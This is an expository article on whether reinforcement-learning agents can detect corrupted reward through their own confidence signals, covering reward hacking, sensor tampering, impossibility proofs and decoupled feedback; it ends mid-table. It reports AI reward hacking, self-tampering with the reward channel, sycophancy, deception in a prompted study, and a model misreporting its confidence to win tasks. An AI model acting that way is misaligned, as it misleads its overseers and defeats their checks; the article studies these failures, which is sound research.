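# Whether learning agents can detect that their own reward is corrupted, and what their confidence reveals

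## Reward, corruption, confidence and calibration

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Researchers have used the method to train game-playing programs and robots, and more recently to refine large language models. In every case somebody had to choose or build the source of the reward, and that source can be faulty. A sensor may break, a scoring program may have a bug, or a points system may reward the wrong behaviour. The agent receives only the reward and has no separate access to what its designers wanted.

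Can a learning agent's internal signals, such as its uncertainty or stated confidence, reveal that its reward is corrupted before its real performance suffers? Stating this question precisely requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning and the statistics of forecasting.

### How a reinforcement learner learns

At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions: for each state, a probability for every available action. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

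$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Training aims at a policy with the highest expected return.

Since nobody knows the return in advance, the agent keeps estimates of it. A value estimate $V(s)$ is the return the agent expects from state $s$ onwards. Knowing $V$ alone does not settle which action to take, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, points out, so many algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$ instead, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning, the usual textbook algorithm, revises that estimate after every step:

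$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the value the agent predicted and the sum of the reward it received and its value estimate for the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of this gap each update closes.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool built around a five-by-five grid, with rewards of +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a pit and −0.1 for every step. The default settings are $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. If all estimates are zero when the agent first steps into the goal, the TD error is 10 and the estimate for that move rises to 3. When the agent next makes the move before it, the reward is −0.1 and the discounted next value is 0.95 × 3, so the TD error is 2.75 and the estimate for that earlier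 move rises to 0.825. Value spreads backwards from the goal by roughly one cell per visit, and the errors shrink towards zero as the predictions catch up with the rewards.

The $r in that formula is the reward the agent received, whether or not it was correct. An agent that has learned to predict a wrong reward can therefore have TD errors as small as those of an agent that has learned to predict the right one.

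### True reward and observed reward

The standard example of a wrong reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The researchers wanted an agent that would finish the race quickly in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress, but the researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

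The true reward reflects what the designers want, which in that story is a fast finish. The agent does not see it directly. Instead, it receives and learns from the observed reward, which here is the points. Reward corruption is any difference between the true and observed rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats the boat race as one instance of a broader problem. In the boat race, the designers had picked a poor measure, and nothing broke. The paper also describes an imagined house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which from then on reads the maximum. In that case the measure may be fine, but the hardware fails. In a third case, tampering, the agent takes over the reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward. The paper represents all three with a function that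 maps the true reward to the observed reward in each state, because from the agent's side they have the same result, a high observed reward where the true reward is low.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high observed reward but low true reward. DeepMind (2020) describes the points in the boat race as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to make the task easier to learn, and observes that they changed the optimal policy to going in circles. The agent had solved the problem it was set, so reward hacking is not a failure to learn. With language models, the source of reward is often a verifier, a program or second model that grades the output during training. A verifier that passes bad answers corrupts the reward in the same sense.

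### Noise, local faults and deceptive reward

Corruption comes in several kinds, and they differ a great deal in how much trouble they cause.

Random noise is the mildest. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, model it as a flip that has nothing to do with where the agent is. If the reward is either good ($r_+$) or bad ($r_-$), a good reward shows up as bad with probability $e_+$ and a bad one shows up as good with probability $e_-$. As long as the two rates add up to less than 1, good outcomes still earn more on average than bad ones; the noise only narrows the gap. An agent that knows the rates can undo the damage by replacing each observed reward with a corrected one. For an observed good reward the correction is

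$$\hat r = \frac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

and for an observed bad reward the same expression with the signs exchanged. Take rewards of 1 and 0 and flip rates of 20 percent each. An observed 1 becomes 1.33 and an observed 0 becomes −0.33. When the true reward is 1, the agent sees a 1 four times in five, and the corrected values average 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33, which is 1. The price is more data, up to about $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$ times as much, or 2.8 times in this case. On five Atari games with error rates of 10 and 30 percent, Wang and colleagues report that the correction raised the average score of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, by 84.6 and 80.8 percent.

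In practice the agent has to estimate the flip rates. It compares repeated rewards for the same action in the same state and treats disagreements as noise. This detects noise because noise varies, but the true reward must be fixed for each state and action, since otherwise the agent can't distinguish real variation from error. Noise can also change the ranking of policies. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) shows that when there are many reward levels instead of two, random perturbations can make a different policy optimal.

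Corruption can also be limited to certain states, as when the robot's sensor works everywhere except in the shower. Everitt and colleagues' positive results assume that the designers have ensured that some states are safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the lab, and that at most a fixed number of the remaining states are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but dropped this because their own examples violate it. In the shower, for instance, the error is about as large as it can be. A local fault need not attract the agent, though. If a dead sensor reads zero in one room, the agent loses only whatever was worth having in that room.

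The dangerous case is deceptive reward: corruption that is consistent and makes bad behaviour look good, so that learning leads the agent towards it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, draw the contrast with noise in statistical terms. Noisy feedback has high variance and no bias, while systematically misleading feedback has low variance and a bias. Comparing repeated rewards is no help against the second, because the repeats agree. The agent also chooses its own data. As it learns that the lagoon pays, it spends more time in the lagoon, and each lap brings more evidence for the same mistake. (The lagoon is a local fault as well as a deceptive one. The categories overlap, and what matters for the harm is which way the error pulls.)

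"Deceptive reward" has an older, different meaning in research on exploration. In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) call reward functions deceptive when they contain local optima, meaning solutions better than anything close by but worse than the best. In one of their tests, a simulated humanoid earns reward for distance travelled but starts just behind a three-sided enclosure. Distance accurately measures what the researchers wanted, but following it greedily leads into the trap. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) gives the example of a person trying to reach the hundredth floor who takes the stairs because each step brings immediate progress, while waiting for the elevator brings none. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) still use the term this way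 in *Reward Inflation*. They put an easy, low-reward goal next to a hard, high-reward one to see how often agents settled for the first, and found that prolonging random exploration made the trap less effective.

The two senses are easy to confuse because the behaviour can be identical. Jueng shows this by changing only the reward for falling into a pit on the grid described above. The agent ended in a pit in all ten runs with the pit reward at +5, and in all ten with it at +20. At +5, the best available policy still goes to the goal, which is worth 6.38 from the start against about 4.0 for the pit. The agent missed the goal because the pit is closer and ends the episode before the goal comes into view. At +20, going to the pit is the best policy under the written reward, worth 16.86. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. Jueng admits first misreading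 the +5 case as reward hacking.

More exploration would solve the agent's problem at +5, but at +20 or in the boat race it would only make the agent more likely to find the faulty reward. From here on, "deceptive reward" means a corrupted reward, not an uncorrupted one that makes search difficult.

### What counts as confidence

A confidence signal is any quantity inside the agent, or reported by it, that an observer can interpret as a measure of how sure the agent is. Five such signals recur in the research.

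| Signal | How to obtain it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior width | Keep a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, such as the reward of an action, and take its spread | How far the data so far pin that quantity down |
| Ensemble disagreement | Train several networks on the same task and compare their predictions | How far the data force different networks to the same answer |
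| Policy entropy | Compute $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ from the policy's action probabilities | How evenly the policy spreads its choices |
| Token probability | Read off the probability a language model assigned to the words it produced | How expected that wording was, given the text before it |
| Stated percentage | Ask a language model how likely it is to be right | The number the model gives in reply |

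Posterior width and ensemble disagreement are both meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate, even if the data are corrupted. A thousand visits to the shower narrow the distribution over the shower's reward, just as a thousand visits to the kitchen narrow the distribution over the kitchen's.

Policy entropy reflects how strongly an agent commits to an action, but it reveals little directly about whether the action is good. The entropy is 2 bits when four actions are equally likely, and about 0.24 bits when one action has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each. Entropy normally falls as an agent settles on a strategy, good or bad, so Zhang and colleagues track how much it fluctuates and how far the policy drifts, as well as the entropy level.

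Language models allow further measures of confidence. One is P(True), the probability a model assigns to a candidate answer being correct when it is shown that answer. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) treats P(True) separately from measures that use the probabilities of the output itself. These signals can disagree. *The Confidence Game* (2026) raises the possibility that a model has well-calibrated internal scores but reports something else, for example because a user who hears a high number is more likely to hand over the task. An observer therefore has to check a stated percentage against outcomes, since it is at best a report of the model's confidence.

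### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example, that an event assigned a probability of 0.8 should happen about 80 percent of the time. The paper adds that calibration alone does not make a forecast good. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

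Discrimination is how well confidence ranks successes above failures, whatever the actual numbers. Three statistics cover most of what researchers report.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{success rate}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

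The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and the score rewards both calibration and probabilities near 0 or 1 when warranted. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

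An agent that reports 90 percent confidence on each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 60 would have a calibration gap of 0.30, because all its predictions fall into one bin, where confidence is 0.90 and the success rate is 0.60. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because every success has the same confidence as every failure.

| What the agent says | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
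| 60% on every task | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the 60 successes, 80% on the 40 failures | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |

The agent that always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot distinguish its failures from its successes. The agent in the last row is the worst calibrated of the three, yet an alarm set at 85 percent would catch every failure it made. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for an alarm, and a paper that reports only a low ECE has not shown that its signal can detect failures.

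Calibration is always measured against a particular outcome, so success also needs a definition. Suppose the 100 tasks are programming problems and the verifier passes 90 of the solutions, 30 of which are wrong. An agent that states 90 percent confidence every time has a calibration gap of zero measured against the verifier and 0.30 measured against what the designers wanted. Both figures are correct. The agent has learned to predict its observed reward very well, but the 0.30 gap is the one that matters to someone worried about reward corruption. Training can also produce ordinary overconfidence, a separate problem in which the stated confidence is too high even by the verifier's count.

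### Early warning

A signal that separates good behaviour from bad in hindsight may still come too late to be useful. Checking this requires plotting the observed return, the true return and the confidence signal over the course of training. When an agent begins to exploit a deceptive reward, the observed return keeps rising while the true return starts to fall. The confidence signal's value as an early warning depends on when it changes relative to that downturn.

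Lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the start of the fall in true performance. If the true return starts to fall after 400,000 steps and the confidence signal crosses its threshold at 250,000, the lead time is 150,000 steps. If the signal crosses at 500,000, the lead time is −100,000 steps, and the alarm is still of some use for detecting the problem but comes too late to warn of it.

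Lead time, the interval between an alarm and the fall in true performance, means little unless the experimenter defines both events in advance. An alarm that goes off at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time but is useless, so any lead time should be reported with the false-alarm rate from runs with an uncorrupted reward. Confidence can also dip for reasons unrelated to corruption, such as when the agent reaches a part of the environment it has not seen before. In some runs lead time is undefined because the agent has no true performance to lose, as when a boat-racing agent finds the lagoon before it has learned to race.

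Only an experimenter who built the corruption can plot the true return. Outside the laboratory, designers have only the observed return, which looks excellent, and any further information the agent's confidence provides.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about how well a learning agent can detect that its own reward is corrupted. Everitt and colleagues proved that if corruption can take any form, an agent cannot distinguish a corrupt reward from an uncorrupted one using only its own observations, so detection requires assumptions or outside information. Zhang and colleagues argue that the way learning unfolds over many updates does provide evidence of misleading feedback, although they don't claim this for an adversary that adapts to the agent. Instead of trying to detect corruption, other researchers have the agent act cautiously wherever it is uncertain, so that a wrong reward does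 less damage. The most recent view is that language models often recognise a faulty reward while they are exploiting it.

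## The view that an agent cannot tell from inside

The argument that an agent cannot detect corrupt reward from inside rests on a short proof by Everitt and colleagues. The proof needs a precise definition of corrupt reward, so they add one function to the standard model of reinforcement learning.

### A world with two reward functions

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function. In the corrupt reward version there are two reward functions. The true reward function $\dot R$ gives each state a number between 0 and 1, and the corruption function $C$ turns that number into the observed reward, in a way that can differ from state to state:

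$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

Suppose the house robot's true reward is 0.9 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. The kitchen sensor works, so $C$ returns the true reward unchanged there. In the shower, $C$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The robot therefore observes 0.9 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. It always knows which room it is in, but it never observes $\dot R$ or $C$.

Neither function changes over time. The agent knows at most that its world belongs to a class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible worlds, so any assumption about corruption is a restriction on that class. In this formalism, an agent is any rule that picks the next action from the history of states, actions and observed rewards, possibly with some randomness. This includes every learning algorithm that works from that history, however much it computes.

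The measure of failure is regret, the true reward an agent misses by not knowing which world it is in:

$$\text{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t) = \max_{\pi'} G_t(\mu,\pi') - G_t(\mu,\pi)$$

Here $G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the expected undiscounted sum of true rewards that policy $\pi$ collects in world $\mu$ over $t$ steps. If the robot stands in the shower for 100 steps, it observes a total reward of 100, the highest possible, and has a regret of 90. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any world of the class.

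### The inverted twin

Everitt and colleagues call their main negative result a No Free Lunch theorem, after similar theorems about optimisation. Suppose rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi,t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\check\pi} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\check\pi,t)$$

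In words, the best possible policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs every world $\mu$ with a twin $\mu^-$. The twin has the same states and transitions, but its true reward is upside down, $\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s)$, and its corruption function turns the reward over again before doing whatever the original did, $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The two inversions cancel:

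$$C^-_s(1-\dot R(s)) = C_s(\dot R(s)) = \hat R(s)$$

An agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way in both. But whenever its true reward is $r$ in one world, it is $1-r$ in the other, so its true returns over $t$ steps in the two worlds add up to $t$.

In the robot's twin world, the kitchen is worth 0.1 and the shower is worth 1. The shower sensor is now correct, and the kitchen sensor reads backwards. Over 100 steps, the robot's options look like this:

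| Policy | Return if the shower sensor is faulty | Regret | Return if the kitchen sensor is faulty | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the shower | 0 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Half the time in each | 45 | 45 | 55 | 45 |

The two regrets add up to 90 in every row, so no division of the robot's time can bring both below 45. The general case works the same way. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest true returns that any policy can get in $\mu$. The highest return in the twin is then $t-m$, and the regrets of a policy with return $G$ in $\mu$ sum to

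$$(M-G) + \big[(t-m)-(t-G)\big] = M-m$$

At least one of the two regrets is $(M-m)/2$ or more. Since $M-m$ is the largest regret any policy can have in $\mu$, applying this bound to the world with the widest gap gives the theorem.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turns the argument into a game with two buttons, one of which earns a point. For four rounds, a scorekeeper accurately reports what each press earned. After that, the point may move to the other button, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, both may happen, or neither. The log is identical whether the point moves and the scorekeeper stays honest, or the point stays where it was and the scorekeeper lies. If both change, the log is the same as if neither had.

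The log alone cannot settle whether the scorekeeper is lying. A rule that calls the scorekeeper a liar whenever the reports flip, and honest otherwise, is right if only the scorekeeper changed or if nothing changed, and wrong if only the payouts changed or if both did. Its accuracy across these four equally common cases is exactly 0.500. Language models still lean towards this rule. When Nik Khah gave Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, only the log and asked for a one-letter verdict, it answered "lying" every time the reports had flipped and 19 percent of the time when they had not. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 83 and 16 percent.

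### What the proof implies for confidence

Everitt and colleagues proved a result about regret and did not discuss alarms, but their construction also implies a limit on confidence signals. An agent computes its posterior width, ensemble disagreement, policy entropy and stated confidence percentage from its observed history, perhaps with some random numbers such as a network's starting weights. Twin worlds produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so any such signal has the same distribution in both.

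An agent can observe the same rewards in two worlds, one where every observed reward equals the true reward and one where the rewards are inverted, so that each observed reward is 1 minus the true one. An alarm based on the agent's observations therefore sounds equally often in both. Lowering its threshold until it catches 95 percent of the inverted runs also makes it sound in 95 percent of the uncorrupted ones. The AUROC on this pair is 0.5 at every step of training, so waiting longer, using a larger network or estimating uncertainty better does not help.

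Prior knowledge doesn't change this result for the pair. An agent that starts out strongly believing that sensors usually work will hold the same belief in both worlds. If inverted worlds are rare, the agent will usually be right to trust its reward, but it is relying on the base rate rather than detecting whether its reward is corrupted.

The limit also applies to signals from the learning process, such as how much a policy drifts between updates, because these too depend only on the history. Self-diagnosis methods like that of Zhang and colleagues can work only when a corrupted reward affects learning differently from an uncorrupted one.

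### More data, more certainty

The twin argument shows that an agent's confidence cannot be used to tell certain pairs of worlds apart. A simpler example shows that confidence can also mislead as data accumulate.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine, each of which pays 0 or 1. Arm A truly pays 1 on 60 percent of pulls, and the agent observes its payouts correctly. Arm B truly pays 1 on 10 percent of pulls, but a faulty sensor reports the opposite of each result, so the agent observes an average of 0.9. If the sample average comes out at 0.9 after $n$ pulls, the usual 95 percent interval for arm B is

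$$0.9 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

The interval runs from about 0.84 to 0.96 after 100 pulls, and from 0.894 to 0.906 after 10,000. The true value of 0.1 is far outside it from early on, and more data makes the agent more confident in the wrong estimate.

After $n$ pulls, the expected squared distance between the agent's estimate and the true mean is $0.8^2 + 0.09/n$, which is 0.6409 for 100 pulls and 0.640009 for 10,000. Only the second term shrinks with experience, and epistemic uncertainty measures only that term.

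Comparing the two arms' intervals is even more misleading. An agent that prefers the higher average soon stops pulling arm A. If it has pulled A 100 times and B 10,000 times, its interval for A is roughly 0.50 to 0.70, about sixteen times as wide as its interval for B. An observer who treated wide intervals as a warning would suspect A, the arm whose reward is not corrupted, while the agent loses 0.5 of true reward on every pull of B. In the twin of this machine, where A truly pays 40 percent of the time and B pays 90 percent, the agent would have the same intervals, but choosing B would be right.

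Everitt and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with Q-learning on a small grid. One tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Between one and four goal tiles correctly displayed a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. After a million steps with one goal tile, the agents averaged an observed reward of 0.923 and a true reward of 0.0085. With four goal tiles, the averages were 0.924 and 0.0092. Across 100 runs, the observed average had a standard deviation of 0.0003. Ensemble disagreement would not have revealed the problem, since the agents all settled on the same corrupted tile.

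### Treating reward as evidence

Both the slot-machine player and the Q-learning agent try to maximise the reward they observe. A more careful agent might treat observed reward only as evidence about true reward. If it came to believe the shower sensor was broken, it would stay out of the shower no matter how high the reading was.

Everitt and colleagues compared two idealised Bayesian agents to see how far this helps. Each agent assigns a prior probability to every world in the class and updates those probabilities on what it observes. The RL agent maximises expected observed reward, while the CR agent (for "corrupt reward") maximises expected true reward.

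They also made the problem much easier. As in their positive results, some states are safe and the rest are risky, and at most $q$ of the risky states are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. High rewards are also common. For any number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$, so at least half of them, for example, have a true reward of at least 0.5.

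Limits on corruption do help in small cases. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, each worth either 0 or 1. The agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and knows that at most one reading is wrong, so the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). The agent can't tell whether either reading is corrupt, but it can still act well by staying in the second state, because the first is never better.

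That escape disappears once two states can be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues proved (their Theorem 16) that for any $q$ greater than 1, and any number of risky states no smaller than $q$, there is a class of worlds that satisfies all of these assumptions and in which the worst-case regret per step of both agents approaches

$$1 - \frac{1}{|S^{\text{risky}}|}$$

With 10 risky states this is 0.9, and with 1,000 it is 0.999, out of a maximum of 1.

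The construction swaps the true rewards of two states. In a simple example, there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the agent can reach each of them in one step. After visiting them all, the CR agent settles in one, say the state that reads 1.0. The class also contains a world with exactly the same readings in which two sensors are wrong, so that the agent's chosen state is truly worth 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 is truly worth 1. The agent behaves identically in this world, so it stays in its chosen state and collects 0.1 per step, while a policy that knew the true rewards would collect 1. The safe states don't help because they are all worth the minimum, and visiting one reveals nothing about the sensors elsewhere.

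For the CR agent, the result requires a condition on the prior. In at least one world of the class, once the agent has observed the reward of every state, one state must have a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others. Everitt and colleagues note that for non-trivial classes, almost every prior meets this condition (the exceptions have measure zero). Some very uniform priors fail it and might leave the agent with several equally attractive states, whereas the construction needs a single favourite. The RL agent needs no condition on its prior because it always goes to the state with the highest observed reward.

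The theorem shows only that some such class exists, not how the agents would do in other classes. The regret is for the worst world in the class, so a CR agent whose prior gives the swapped world a probability of 1 percent may still do very well on average. Its confidence could even be perfectly calibrated. Suppose that, given the ten readings, the agent puts a 5 percent probability on its favourite being corrupt. If the agent's prior matches the true distribution of worlds, the favourite will be corrupt in 5 percent of the worlds that produce those readings. But the agent reports the same 5 percent in every one of them, including those where it is losing nearly everything, so its confidence can't be used to tell these worlds apart.

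### Stable mistakes from a wrong world model

The CR agent at least considers the true world possible. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that cannot represent it. The paper calls a set of world models misspecified if, for some action, every model in the set gives the wrong probabilities for what happens next. An agent with such a set still learns by settling on the model that best fits its experience, and it still chooses the best action according to that model, but its actions determine what it experiences.

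The stable points of this loop are Berk-Nash equilibria, a concept from economics. An action is an equilibrium if always taking it produces data whose best-fitting model makes that action look best. The main example that Xu and colleagues work through is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. A sycophantic answer wins approval with probability $p_S$ and an honest one with probability $p_H$. The agent wrongly assumes that the two must add up to 1, so that it has a single number $\theta$ to learn, the approval rate for agreeing, and takes $1-\theta$ to be the rate for honesty. If it agrees with the user in a share $\pi$ of its answers, its best-fitting estimate is

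$$\theta^* = \pi\, p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

The agent agrees with users if $\theta^*$ is above 0.5 and is honest if it is below.

Suppose sycophancy wins approval 60 percent of the time and honesty 80 percent. An agent that always agrees sees 60 percent approval, concludes that honesty would win 40 percent, and keeps agreeing. One that is always honest sees 80 percent approval, concludes that agreeing would win 20 percent, and stays honest. Both habits are stable, although honesty wins approval more often. By the formula, the agent's estimate favours honesty only once more than a quarter of its answers are honest. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only stable outcome under this flawed model when $p_H > 0.5 > p_S$, whereas under a correct model $p_H > p_S$ would be enough. If both rates are below 0.5, neither habit is stable and the agent alternates between them.

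This failure doesn't require reward corruption, since approval in the example correctly ranks honesty above agreement. An agent that always agrees predicts 60 percent approval and gets 60 percent, so it has no prediction error to lower its confidence in its model. But if it is honest in one answer out of ten, it predicts 44 percent approval for those answers and gets 80. A test of how well the model fits each action would then show the error in the agent's own record. No such test could detect the inverted twin, because the history is the same in both worlds.

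Xu and colleagues also model deception, using an agent whose estimate of its chance of being caught is limited to a fixed range. In their test version, honesty earns 10 points, successful deception earns 100 and getting caught loses 100, so deception is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 0.45. An agent whose estimate cannot go above 0.1 expects at least 80 points from deceiving, so it will keep deceiving even if the true risk is 0.9 and it averages −80.

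The experimenters tried this on six families of language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, set the range of beliefs. Each model then played 50 rounds with its last ten results in view. Models with the overconfident prompt deceived almost every time, even as the chance of getting caught approached 1, while models with a pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. The behaviour matches the theory, but it is weak evidence about what models learn from rewards. The experimenters supplied the persistent belief through the prompt and updated no weights, so the models may have been following their instructions despite contrary evidence in their last ten results.

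### How much a worst case settles

Everitt and colleagues describe their No Free Lunch theorem as unsurprising. If every corruption function is possible, observed reward has effectively no connection to true reward, and nobody should expect an agent to infer one from the other. The natural objection is that real faults are more limited, since a broken sensor may get stuck or drop readings but seldom inverts the entire reward function.

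Much of the work on robust learning starts from narrower classes. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) assumes that each reward is a genuine, if noisy, sample with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and that otherwise an adversary can set it to any value, however large. This adversary can badly distort a simple average. But if $\varepsilon$ is well below one half, most of the rewards from any state are genuine, so the adversary can't build the inverted twin, which requires controlling essentially all of the rewards.

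*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes a calculation that shows where the boundary lies for one simple kind of fault. In the training of language models, an answer's advantage measures how much better it scored than other answers to the same question. Suppose that, with probability $p$, a fault reverses the scores of the whole group of answers at once. If tests determine all the scores, the expected advantages become

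$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{A}'] = (1-2p)\,\mathbf{A}$$

At $p = 0.2$, the average training update points in the right direction with 60 percent of its usual strength. At $p = 0.5$, the average update is zero, and at $p = 1$ it is exactly reversed, which is the case of the inverted twin. According to the paper, this pattern is a property of the particular corruption rule, and faulty verifiers in general need not behave this way.

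These two results concern learning despite corruption rather than detecting it. Both avoid the theorem by assuming something about the corruption that the agent could not have learned from its rewards. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) also keeps the formalism of Everitt and colleagues and restricts the form of corruption. Decoupled feedback instead adds information, by letting an agent learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state.

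A general preference for simple explanations might not remove the need for a specific assumption about faults. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) acknowledges that this preference is the usual way around No Free Lunch theorems, but argues that it fails in the related problem of inferring what a person wants from behaviour that may be irrational. Someone who pursues a goal competently acts identically to someone who pursues the opposite goal with perfectly inverted planning, and describing the second person takes barely more information because it only adds a pair of minus signs.

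The inverted twin also adds only a pair of inversions, so a preference for simplicity should favour the honest world by a small margin. That margin may be enough for an agent to trust an honest reward, but the same preference favours trusting a deceptive one. When a shower reads 1, the simplest explanation is that showers are valuable and the sensor works. This preference gives the agent a reason to choose between worlds that look the same, but the agent makes the same choice in both, so the preference cannot help it detect corruption.

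In their proofs, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always knows its state, that corruption depends only on the state and never changes, and that there are finitely many states. They list hidden states, corruption that the agent's own actions can alter, and infinite state spaces as open problems. In an infinite space, the agent has to generalise from states it has visited to states it has not, and an odd reading might stand out from those in similar states. But to treat that reading as a fault, the agent would have to assume that similar states have similar true rewards, which again restricts the class.

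The theorems also do not show how often real faults resemble the inverted twin or the swapped pair of states. If most faults make rewards erratic, or make them conflict with something else the agent has good reason to believe, a confidence signal could perform far better than chance in practice. However, that success would extend only to the kinds of faults it had been tested on.

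## What outside information makes detection possible

The house robot can observe the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its reward sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues call such a state self-observing. The robot can't check the inflated reading against anything it sees in other rooms. Designers can address this by letting the robot observe the shower's reward from somewhere else, or by assuming enough about faults that the robot can identify a corrupt reward.

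### Checking a state from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues call the first approach decoupled feedback. In state $s$, the agent receives a pair $\langle s', \hat R_s(s') \rangle$, where $s'$ is a randomly chosen state and $\hat R_s(s')$ is the reward of $s'$ as it appears from $s$. If the agent cannot assess $s'$ from $s$, the reading is blank, written #. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every reading is blank except the one for the current state. With decoupled feedback, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful, and the short circuit in the shower would not affect the answer.

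This assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it gets a reading, not on which state the reading describes, and that at most $q$ places are corrupt. The assumption fits a broken sensor better than a human supervisor, since someone who misjudges showers will do so whichever room the robot asks from.

The two-state example from the previous section, in which at most one state is corrupt, shows what the extra readings add.

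| Agent | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The decoupled agent can rule out every other possibility because both places would have to be corrupt to produce matching wrong readings. If it had instead read (0, 1) in state 1 and (0, 0) in state 2, it would know that one place was corrupt but not which one. The second state's reward would therefore remain uncertain, and the agent would need a third observer to correct the fault.

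Everitt and colleagues' Theorem 19 gives a general condition for learning the true reward. The agent must be able to travel between any two states in finite expected time, and for every state $s'$ at least one of the following must hold:

- the agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from a state known to be safe;
- the agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from more than $2q$ states.

If so, some exploration policy learns the entire true reward function in finite expected time. A reading from a safe state settles the matter directly. Otherwise the agent takes a majority vote. With $q = 1$ it needs three observers, say the kitchen, the hall and the shower, all giving readings of the shower's reward, which is truly 0:

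| Corrupt place | Kitchen | Hall | Shower | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
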